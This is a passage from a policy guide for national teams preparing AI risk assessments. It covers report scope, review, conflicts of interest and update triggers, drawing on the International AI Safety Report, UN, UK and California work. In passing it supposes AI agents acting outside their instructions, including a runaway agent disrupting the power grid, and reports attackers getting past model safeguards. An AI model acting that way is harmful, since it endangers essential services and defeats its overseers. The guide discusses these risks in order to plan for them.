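| Narrow by | Example | What this may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | General-purpose AI only | Facial recognition and other specialised tools |
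| Period | Harms before 2031 | Slow changes, and systems that nobody has built yet |
| Harm | Threats to life and essential services | Loss of privacy or of legal rights |
| Decision served | Next year's budget for emergency planning | Risks that only a regulator can reduce |
| Depth | Half a page on every risk and a full study of five | Detail about most of the risks |

Narrowing by depth is usually the safest choice, because every risk that passed the inclusion rule stays in the report. The short entries should give each risk's tier and the date of its full study, so that departments don't assume a risk is small because its entry is short. The team can then choose which risks to study first based on the decision that the report serves. For example, if ministers must decide by spring whether officials may order a data centre to shut down, the team should start with the risks for which that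 power would matter.

Limits on scope that each seem sensible can together exclude a risk the report should cover. For example, a report limited to general-purpose AI, harms before 2031 and threats to life would exclude the gradual displacement of people from public decisions.

### Five publications in 21 months

The *International AI Safety Report* has changed its scope several times. Governments commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 with a one-year mandate. It appeared as an interim edition in May 2024, a full report in January 2025, two short updates in October and November 2025, and a second edition in February 2026.

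*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits of the interim edition. The interim edition covered what advanced general-purpose AI could do, what harm it might cause, and how well people could test it and reduce its dangers. It left out other kinds of AI, such as recommendation algorithms, and did not weigh the benefits. Its writers used only published sources and had no way to take in secret evidence, company data or the views of the public. These limits probably helped them finish in six months.

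The full report of January 2025 covered only general-purpose AI but included a broad range of harms, such as bias, environmental damage, and privacy and copyright violations. Planning for the next edition ran from February to July. Without the updates, readers would have waited 13 months for anything new.

Each update dealt with one part of the subject. The October update covered progress in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, along with biological risks, cyber attacks and the difficulty of overseeing more capable models. The November update, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), covered safeguards and risk management. It reported that the number of companies with published safety frameworks had more than doubled that year to at least 12, and that skilled attackers given ten tries could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. It left society's resilience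 to the next edition.

The November update had 13 named writers besides its chair, while the February edition had a team of over 30. The update also gave the larger team material to start from, because it covers much of what is in the February edition's chapter on risk management.

For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, and said so in a footnote. They kept the effects on jobs and human autonomy, wrote the promised section on resilience, and added more specific scenarios and forecasts.

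| Publication | In scope | Left out or moved | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim edition, May 2024 | Capabilities, safeguards and risks of general-purpose AI | Other kinds of AI, benefits, unpublished evidence | A first shared account of the science |
| Full report, January 2025 | General-purpose AI, including bias, environment, privacy and copyright | Other kinds of AI | A completed version of the interim edition |
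| First update, October 2025 | New capabilities and the risks they bring | Safeguards, which moved to November | Evidence on autonomy, biology and cyber attacks |
| Second update, November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management | Resilience, which moved to February | Evidence on how well safeguards work |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Emerging risks | Bias, environment, privacy, copyright | Resilience, scenarios and forecasts |

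The authors explained that the narrower scope would complement the work of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. The panel published its first report in July 2026, five months later. A national team that leaves a subject to another body should find out when that body will publish and, if necessary, include a short entry on the subject to cover the gap until then.

Because this report is international, it does not estimate how likely a risk is to harm a particular country, or how badly. A national team can't take those estimates from it, but can cite it on how AI models work and what they can do. Describing this takes months, and over 100 experts have already helped to do it. Relying on their account leaves the team more time for questions that nobody abroad will answer, such as how long the country's hospitals could run without their computers. The team can also copy the report's practice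 of publishing short updates, each on one subject, and of listing the topics dropped from its scope since the last edition.

### A short horizon and a public draft

In 2023, UK government officials limited *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* to the main risks up to 2025 and left out military uses. They gave three reasons in the paper: the technology was changing quickly, there was no agreed way to compare models, and the technology's uses were very broad. Other officials were writing scenarios for 2030 at the time, so the government was not ignoring later years.

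The short horizon let the officials make statements that readers could soon check. They gave open-source models a 10–20% chance, which they termed "highly unlikely", of overtaking the leading commercial models by 2025. In November 2025 open-weight models were still behind, though by less than a year. But the short horizon also meant that the paper was soon less useful. The officials expected AI to add to the risks from other technologies, such as biotechnology, mostly after 2025, so they left those risks largely unexamined. The government updated the web page in April 2025 without extending the horizon. A government that chooses such a short horizon needs to set a date for the next report from the start.

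California's report on the most advanced AI models had a narrower subject and an open drafting process. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for it in September 2024. That December, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) promised a draft, a chance to comment and a final report by summer 2025. It published the draft on 18 March and the final text on 17 June. The report sets out policy principles and is not a risk assessment, but a national team could use the same procedure.

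The public had three weeks to comment on the draft. The Computing Community Consortium told researchers about it on 31 March, eight days before the deadline, in *California Seeks Feedback on Draft Report Guiding Oversight of AI Frontier Models* (2025). The draft still received over 60 submissions. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, list their changes section by section:

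- **Introduction:** new evidence of risks from advanced AI, and more on how state policy relates to federal policy.
- **Lessons from other industries:** more on the incentives that regulation creates, and on building in safety early.
- **Transparency:** a warning that compulsory disclosure may face challenges under the constitutional right to free speech, and a mention of protection for whistleblowers who are not employees.
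- **Incident reporting:** a stronger case for starting with a narrow definition, so that trivial reports don't bury important ones.
- **Thresholds for regulation:** stronger criticism of rules based only on the computing power used to train a model.

Some commenters thought the computing-power thresholds were necessary, while others wanted the report to reject them more firmly. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) supported thresholds but warned that more efficient algorithms and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, could make them obsolete. The final text mentions both problems. LawAI's comment may have led to this, but the published summary names no commenters, so outsiders can't confirm it.

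Commenters also asked for more on jobs, education, public funding and the state's ability to regulate. The authors recorded these requests as subjects for future work instead of adding chapters on them. This kept the report on schedule and showed people who had asked for a chapter that someone had read their request. It did not explain why the group rejected particular criticisms, which a table of comments and responses would have done.

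### One report or two?

After a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and an Oxford research group, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single international report on AI can be broad, quick, scientifically independent and politically accepted at once. Many governments care more about AI's economic benefits than about its most extreme dangers, and would ignore a report that covers only the dangers. A broader report would satisfy them but take longer and create more to disagree about. Governments are more likely to accept a report they help write, but they may weaken its findings.

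They therefore proposed two reports:

| | Broad report | Narrow report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Many benefits and risks of AI | Risks from advanced AI |
| Who decides the content | Scientists and governments together | Independent scientists |
| How often | Every few years | At least once a year |
| Host | United Nations | A separate body, such as the OECD |
| Main strength | Governments accept it | Speed and technical depth |

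The broad report would resemble those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries need line-by-line approval from 195 member states. An IPCC report typically takes five to seven years. The two AI reports could share experts and events, but neither should delay the other.

International reporting on AI now has roughly two tracks, the *International AI Safety Report* and the work of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, from farming to child safety, and the panel plans annual reports and short briefs on urgent subjects. But independent experts write the panel's report, so it lacks the line-by-line political agreement that was the main reason for having a broad report. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the United Nations might dilute the material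 on risk and fail to win governments over. According to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also co-chairs the panel. This makes coordination easier but makes the two reports less independent of each other.

A single country has less need for the political track than a group of 195 states does, because its ministers can instruct departments to contribute. But departments bargain over wording much as states do, and some risks change much faster than others. Consulting teachers and employers on how AI affects skills may take a year, and the evidence on loss of control could change several times before it ends.

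A large country could publish a broad report every two years or so and have its AI safety institute write a short technical update every six months. The institute should be free to publish its update even if the departments have not agreed on the broad report. A small country may not have enough specialists for both. It would do better to write one national report and take its technical evidence from the international report.

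### What six months of delay costs

METR's measure of task length doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months, so a team that freezes its text for six months before publication will describe systems about a third as capable, on this measure, as those in use. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for the years since 2023, which gives a slightly smaller gap.

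| Age of the text | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 7 times |
| 24 months | 100 times | 48 times |

The trend is more reliable than any single measurement. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for a model from February had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the test. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.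 The doubling time could also be biased if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

An AI that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous, and Naam argues that the length of tasks AI can do reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A report that stopped taking new evidence in March and came out in October would have given half the October estimate.

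Statements about current AI models go out of date faster than other parts of a national report. The number of hospitals that can work without computers, for example, may hardly change in a year. The team should therefore put all of these statements about models in a short annex, with a date and a source for each, and refer to it from the entries. Someone can then replace the annex in a few days without revising the rest of the report.

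### A twelve-month calendar

This illustrative calendar assumes a team of five and a first edition with five full entries.

| Month | Work | What freezes at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree on the mandate, time horizons and inclusion rule | Terms of the report |
| 2–3 | Scan for risks and write the list of candidates | Nothing |
| 4 | Consult on the list for four weeks | List of candidates |
| 5–6 | Collect and discuss experts' estimates; sort the risks into tiers | Ranking, and the scope of this edition |
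| 7–9 | Write five full entries and 25 short ones | Main text, except for corrections |
| 10 | Send the draft to reviewers and the public | Nothing |
| 11 | Revise, answer comments, replace the annex on current models | All text |
| 12 | Check for secrets, lay out and publish | Nothing |

At publication, the annex will be about a month old, the main text about three months old, and the experts' estimates six months old. AI systems can change a good deal in six months, so in month 11 the team should send the experts the new annex and ask whether they would change any of their answers.

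Running peer review and public consultation together saves a month on a tight schedule, but members of the public may spend time on a passage that a specialist is about to correct. If the work falls behind, the team should move a full entry to the next edition and keep the publication date. The team could publish a short update every six months and a new edition every two years, compared with up to four years between editions of Britain's Chronic Risks Analysis.

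A change log lets readers find what is new without comparing two long documents. These entries are invented:

| Date | Entry | Change | Reason | Effect on tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Blackout caused by an AI agent | Mean estimate raised from 9.8% to 24% | An audit found that contractors often give agents remote access | Contested to top |
| 3 March | Gradual displacement from public decisions | Planted errors that officials caught: 20 of 50, down from 45 | New test | None |
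| 10 March | AI-assisted fraud | Yearly losses corrected from £2 billion to £1.2 billion | Police had counted some cases twice | None |

### When to update early

Some events should not wait for the next date in the calendar. The team can agree on a few triggers before publication, such as these:

1. An independent evaluator finds that AI is progressing at least twice as fast as the report assumes.
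2. An AI agent acting outside its instructions disrupts an essential service in the country, or comes close to doing so.
3. A safeguard that an entry relies on turns out not to work.
4. A policy assumption fails, for example because governments sign an agreement to slow AI development.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) might well have met the condition on the pace of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers, so officials should ask to see such evidence in confidence. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a trigger should start a quick review by the expert panel rather than automatically change any estimate.

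The team can test its update triggers against the past year's events. A trigger that would have been met every month is too sensitive, and people will soon ignore it. "Any serious AI incident anywhere" would fail this test in 2026. A named official, preferably outside the department responsible for the risk, should decide whether an event qualifies. The update can be two pages long and appear within a fortnight, because readers mainly need to know which entries to stop relying on.

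### Drawbacks of drafting in stages

Every new text needs reviewers, and the same few specialists tend to get the requests. The advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* gave feedback on the November update and on a full edition published only three months later. Reviewers who receive a third draft in a year may skim it or pass it to a junior colleague. To reduce their workload, the team can send them only the changed passages and let each reviewer skip every other update.

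Hard subjects are also easy to postpone. A risk with many recorded incidents, such as cyber attacks, gives authors plenty to write about, whereas gradual displacement has almost no incidents and no obvious lead department. A team could postpone it in every edition for reasons that seem sensible each time. Bengio and colleagues handled one postponement well by announcing in November that they would cover resilience in the next edition and doing so in February. A national team could postpone a full study once. After that, it should publish whatever it has, even if that is mostly a list of questions and the names of people who might answer them.

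Repeated drafting can also soften a text. One official might change "will" to "may" and another might add "in some circumstances", until a clear finding becomes too vague to dispute. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. But softening is not inevitable. California's final report criticised computing thresholds more strongly than its draft did.

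Publishing dissent can reduce the pressure to compromise. Ireland's representative thought the interim *International AI Safety Report* was too negative in tone, and recorded this in a brief published dissent. A national team could offer departments the same option. Before publication, someone who did not write the report should compare the first draft with the last and list every claim that has become weaker. If the authors first wrote that hospitals would have to turn patients away after two days, but the final draft has only "possible disruption to some services", they should be able to point to the evidence that changed their minds. If they can't, they should restore the two-day estimate.

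## Peer review and conflicts of interest

Authors who have worked on a draft for months stop noticing its mistakes, so the team needs other people to look for them. If it asks for general comments, one reviewer may correct the spelling and another may object to government policy, while nobody checks the footnotes. Four separate reviews, each with its own question, work better.

| Review | Question | Who should do it | When | What it can establish |
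|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Does the source support the sentence? | Fact-checkers from outside the team; companies, for statements about their own systems | As authors finish each entry | Figures are accurate and up to date |
| Method | Do the rules for scoring make sense, and did the team follow them? | Statisticians, risk analysts and people who have used earlier assessments | Before the ranking, and again after it | The ranking follows from the published rules |
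| Balance and omissions | What would an informed critic say is missing? | Specialists who disagree with each other, and people who would have to deal with the harm | On the full draft | The report describes the main views fairly |
| Policy | Could departments act on this? | Ministries | After the specialists' corrections | Officials understand the text and can use it |

A draft that passes one review can still fail another. A statistician may approve every calculation in a report that omits the most serious risk, and a ministry may accept an entry because it is too vague to require the ministry to do anything.

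### What review cannot establish

None of the four reviews can confirm the probability of an event that has never happened. If ten reviewers call a 5% estimate reasonable, the team has ten more opinions, probably from people who have read the same papers as the original experts.

Reviewers can find faults in the reasoning behind a probability. Suppose an entry gives a 5% chance of a blackout caused by an AI agent. It also states that this could happen only if contractors give agents remote access, and gives that a 2% chance. At least one of the figures must be wrong, because an event can't be more likely than something it requires. A reviewer might also notice a hidden assumption, such as that grid operators won't change their rules for five years. But once the team has corrected both faults, nobody can test whether the right answer is 1% or 2%. The report should therefore say that reviewers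 checked the reasoning behind its probabilities, not that the probabilities were peer-reviewed.

### Who has the last word

The chair of the *International AI Safety Report* has the final say on its scope, choice of writers and wording, under the rules for the first edition set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). A panel with one nominee from each country at the 2023 AI Safety Summit and one from the United Nations meets at least twice and comments on drafts. The chair tries to reach consensus with the panel and decides if that fails. Members who still disagree may have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix, as Ireland's representative did in 2024.

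Countries have nominated both government officials and academics to the expert panel of the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government's 2025 membership notice lists Canada's Chief Science Advisor, a government official, and a university professor from Brazil. For the 2026 edition, the panel gave "technical feedback only", and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. A nominee who wanted a softer finding therefore had to give a technical reason. This makes political pressure harder to apply, though a government can often find a technical argument for what it wants.

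Outside specialists saw early drafts of that edition. A combined draft then went to the panel, to a group of senior researchers, to 30 civil society organisations and to 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No member of the writing team listed any of these five companies as an affiliation.

The report names its reviewers, so outsiders can check how independent they are. Five of the 30 civil society organisations that reviewed it, including the Carnegie Endowment and the Alan Turing Institute, also had someone on the writing team. The reviewers from those five may have been different people from the writers, but an author's colleagues are less likely than outsiders to be independent critics. Another of the 30, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry.

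The climate panel has much more formal procedures, which the IPCC (2018) has published:

| | *International AI Safety Report* | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Order of review | Outside specialists, then country nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | Experts, then experts and governments together, then governments alone on the summary |
| Minimum time to comment | None in the 2024 rules | Normally six weeks for experts, then eight for experts and governments |
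| Who handles the comments | A secretariat, which collates them | Two to four review editors for each chapter |
| Who decides the wording | The chair and writers | Lead authors for the chapters; governments, line by line, for the summary |
| Publication of comments | Not required by the 2024 rules | Drafts, comments and replies, after the report is final |

A review editor is a referee between authors and reviewers, and must not be an author or reviewer of the same material. The IPCC (2024) expects review editors to make sure that authors properly consider comments and that the text reflects genuine controversies. The AI report's rules don't include this role. Staff from the British government's AI Security Institute and from Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio works, run the report's secretariat, so neither institute is a neutral referee.

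Governments negotiate only the summary of an IPCC report line by line. After they accept the full report, authors may still change its chapters to match the approved summary, provided they list the changes in writing. A national report faces similar pressure, because a busy minister may read only the summary. Someone independent should compare the summary with the entries just before publication.

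The IPCC's review timetable is too slow for a national team. Its two main review rounds take at least 14 weeks, and if METR's trend continues, the length of tasks that AI can complete would nearly double in that time. But a national team could still use review editors and publish its replies to reviewers, which would add only a few days.

### An outside review of the British method

In January 2021 Britain's Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 edition of its classified risk assessment. Joan Cordiner, a professor of engineering, chaired the review. The Academy interviewed people who manage risks in government and industry, and wrote 17 case studies of methods such as Shell's long-range scenarios. It examined how officials designed scenarios, linked risks to each other, chose time periods, used data and involved outsiders.

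The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* identifies five assumptions the method appeared to depend on. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had explained them to the departments doing the work. One was that preparing for the reasonable worst case also prepares a country for milder, more probable cases. This is often true of floods, since boats bought for a large flood also work in a small one, but it is a less safe assumption for AI. A plan to shut down a data centre might stop a runaway agent attacking the power grid, but it would be little use against thousands of small errors in benefit payments.

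The Academy made 13 recommendations. The table compares six of them with what the government has since done in public:

| Recommendation | Later practice |
|---|---|
| Assess chronic risks in a separate but linked process | The Chronic Risks Analysis appeared in 2025 |
| Use a range of scenarios for each risk | Some risks now have several |
| Involve outside experts at every stage | Expert panels with independent chairs review the assessment |
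| Review risks as often as they need it, rather than on a fixed cycle | The government updates the register "at appropriate intervals" |
| Stop using likelihood as the main basis for priorities | The register still scores likelihood alongside impact |
| Try a matrix of impact against preparedness, starting with one risk | The register has not adopted it |

Officials also now estimate the chance of most risks occurring within five years, rather than within one year as they did in 2019. The Academy had warned that short periods leave little time to build defences.

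The Academy's influence on these changes is hard to determine. The Academy reported that the government had adopted many of its recommendations for the next assessment, and the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* credits the review with contributing to changes in 2023. Both institutions had reason to emphasise the review's influence, in Sheffield's case because Cordiner works there. The UK government called the review "semi-independent" and considered it alongside a House of Lords committee's report and contributions from several hundred people. The Academy also recommended that officials record every change of method and evaluate its effect. Without such a published record, outsiders have to infer causes from dates.

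The Academy's review came after the 2019 edition, so it could improve only later ones. A team writing its first report on AI should have its method reviewed before it ranks the risks, because correcting a bad rule at that stage takes an afternoon, while correcting it later takes another round of expert estimates.

### Independence on the UN panel

Reviewers and authors may have interests that affect their judgement, and a government can't manage these unless it knows about them. The dispute over the UN's scientific panel on AI is about how much the public should also know about these interests.

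The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres described the panel as "fully independent" at the report's launch, recorded in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report gave readers too little evidence of its independence. The panel's report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector) but not the amounts or conditions, and it contains no declarations of members' interests. The critics also want to know whether governments can influence the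 text, since member states appointed the panel and its reports are timed for a UN meeting on AI governance.

Some of their objections concern the content. The report warns that AI developers often assess the safety of their own systems, but its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. It doesn't explain how the panel chose its priorities, and on disagreements between members it notes only that "no member endorses every point". The emphasis on catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some prominent members. That may be because they judged the evidence correctly, but readers can't tell without knowing how the panel chose its topics.

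Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Members may have declared their interests privately. An early draft of the UN resolution would have required them to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but a disclosure to UN officials doesn't help an outside reader. It is unclear whether the panel has responded to the criticism. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, which would be a natural place to respond.

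According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential and has a committee review them. The critics favour published individual declarations and a committee that can exclude members from particular decisions. They also propose pooled funding and separating the panel from its secretariat, which is based in a UN office with its own policy goals. A national team based in a department that promotes AI has a similar conflict of interest.

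Their own article shows why disclosure is useful. It states that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and an editor's note adds that the website publishing the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can take both facts into account, though neither makes the criticism wrong.

### Should company staff take part?

A government can exclude company staff from work on the report, or admit them and disclose their interests. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) combine the two approaches in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They would close the central committee to anyone who works for a company or a government, or earns significant consulting income from one. Companies would advise through a separate council, and each working group of 15–20 experts could include up to three people with industry ties. They argue that the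 committee needs independence to be credible, but that industry professionals know the most about AI's capabilities and risks.

Excluding current company employees is easy to check, but it misses some conflicts of interest. Under this proposal, a former employee could join the committee the day after leaving a company, perhaps while still holding its shares. The exclusion also wouldn't make the report independent of governments, because a council of 40 member states could rewrite it by a two-thirds majority (27 votes).

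Disclosing conflicts of interest, rather than excluding people who have them, lets more experts take part, but readers must then work out how far to discount each opinion. If someone declares shares in an AI developer, readers still can't tell what that person would have said without them. Financial declarations also miss other interests, such as a researcher's wish to be proved right about a danger they have warned of for years.

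A national team could exclude people with current company ties from writing and editing, where a small change in wording is hardest to detect, but let them review facts. The case for excluding them from ranking risks is less clear, because a panel on AI agents needs people who build them. The team can include a few and publish the results with and without their answers. Suppose seven outsiders put a risk at 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 20%, and three company employees put it at 1% or less. The median is 5% without the employees and 4% with them. If a risk needs 5% for a full entry, readers should know that the employees' answers decide whether this one gets it.

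Everyone who writes or reviews the report or ranks its risks, including campaigners and officials, should declare their employers, grants, consulting and shares for the past three years, along with any strong public position on the subject. These declarations should affect what each person works on. For example, someone with shares in a company shouldn't review the entry on an accident that the company's AI agent caused.

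### Checking one figure

The UK Government's Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025 states that the computing power used to train AI models "is currently doubling every 3-4 months", and also gives the figure as a stand-alone statistic at the start of the AI entry. The figure was out of date, but it remained after experts challenged the drafts.

The footnote leads to the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), which took the figure from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). That paper found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The government therefore called the figure current in 2025, seven years after the period it described had ended. The 2023 review also gives inconsistent doubling times for computing power at the frontier, with six months in one passage and five to six months in another.

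OpenAI's figure was reasonable for its time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) later extended the data, and a post adapted from it, *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute*, explains the difference. For roughly the years OpenAI studied, the newer data give a doubling time of 3.7 months. Adding models up to early 2022 raises the doubling time to 5.7 months. Growth may have slowed after 2017, or OpenAI may have combined two groups of models, so that a few exceptionally large ones near the end made the trend look steeper.

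Newer estimates put the doubling time close to 5.7 months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), available three months before the British analysis, gives fourfold to fivefold annual growth. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives fivefold. The estimates cover slightly different sets of models, but none of the newer ones supports a doubling time of three to four months.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth in five years, if the trend held |
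|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 12 times | 205,000 times |
| *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute* | 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 1,500 times |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) | Since 2010 | 5–6 months | 4–5 times | 1,000–3,100 times |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 times | 3,000 times |

The mistake did little harm in the Chronic Risks Analysis, whose readers needed to know only that computing power was growing fast. It would matter much more in a report that looks further ahead, because over five years OpenAI's old rate implies almost 70 times as much growth as Epoch AI's current one. Even the current rate may not last. Epoch AI found that longer training runs had contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and that runs may reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Developers could compensate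 by using more chips.

A fact-checker could have found the problem by asking six questions:

1. Did the cited source measure this, or is it quoting someone else?
2. Which years does the measurement cover?
3. Does the source give a different figure elsewhere?
4. Which AI models does the figure describe?
5. Has anyone published a newer estimate?
6. Would the entry's conclusion change if the figure were wrong?

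A reviewer might also have asked who wrote the source. Zoubin Ghahramani, who led the 2023 review, was a Cambridge professor and a vice president at Google, which sells computing power. The review called for more public spending on computing, and faster growth in demand strengthens that case. The review lists Ghahramani's affiliations and includes slower figures, so there is no sign that the interest affected the number, but it is still a reason to look for a second source.

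The corrected sentence could have read: "The computing power used to train notable AI models has grown four to five times a year since 2010 (estimate from April 2025)." The next editor can then see from the dates when the figure needs replacing.

### A review brief

This brief is for a first edition with five full entries and 25 short ones. It goes to every reviewer with the draft, and asks five questions:

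1. Which claims do you doubt most, and what evidence would settle each one?
2. Which step in the pathway to harm is weakest?
3. What is missing from the report, including anything the team rejected earlier?
4. What would someone who considers this risk much larger or smaller say, and does the entry answer them?
5. Where is the wording stronger or weaker than the evidence?

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
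| Facts | Two fact-checkers, as authors finish each entry in months 7–9; they check the annex on current AI models in month 11 |
| Method | Two reviewers, in month 1 and again after the ranking in month 6 |
| Balance and omissions | Two specialists for each full entry, chosen because they disagree, and three people who read the whole draft; four weeks in month 10 |
| Policy | One set of written comments from each ministry; two weeks in month 11, on the corrected draft |
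| Review editors | Two people who have neither written nor reviewed any of the report |
| Company staff | May correct facts about their employer's systems, but may not be specialist reviewers |
| Secret material | Two reviewers with security clearance read it and publish a short statement on whether the public text represents it fairly |
| Publication | Names, declarations of interest, comments and replies appear on the same day as the report |

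This makes 21 reviewers and review editors, not counting the ministries. The team should pay the outsiders, especially the fact-checkers. If each full entry cites 60 sources and each source takes 20 minutes to check, checking all five entries will take 100 hours, or nearly seven working days for each fact-checker.

Secrecy can exclude the people best placed to find a mistake. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that secrecy sometimes separated those who analysed threats from those who would respond to them. The Academy recommended reviewing the classification of each part of the British assessment so that more outsiders could take part. A hospital manager doesn't need to know how an intelligence agency learned about an attack to judge how long the hospital could run without its computers. The team can show the manager only the part of the entry that describes the loss of the computers.

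Authors should make the final decisions about the text, because nobody else can keep 30 entries consistent. But a review editor should send back any reply that doesn't address the reviewer's comment. If a specialist still thinks an entry is seriously wrong, the report should print the objection beside it, in up to 200 words. Any dissent from a ministry should appear under the ministry's name, so that a ministry that wants a risk to look smaller has to make its case in public.
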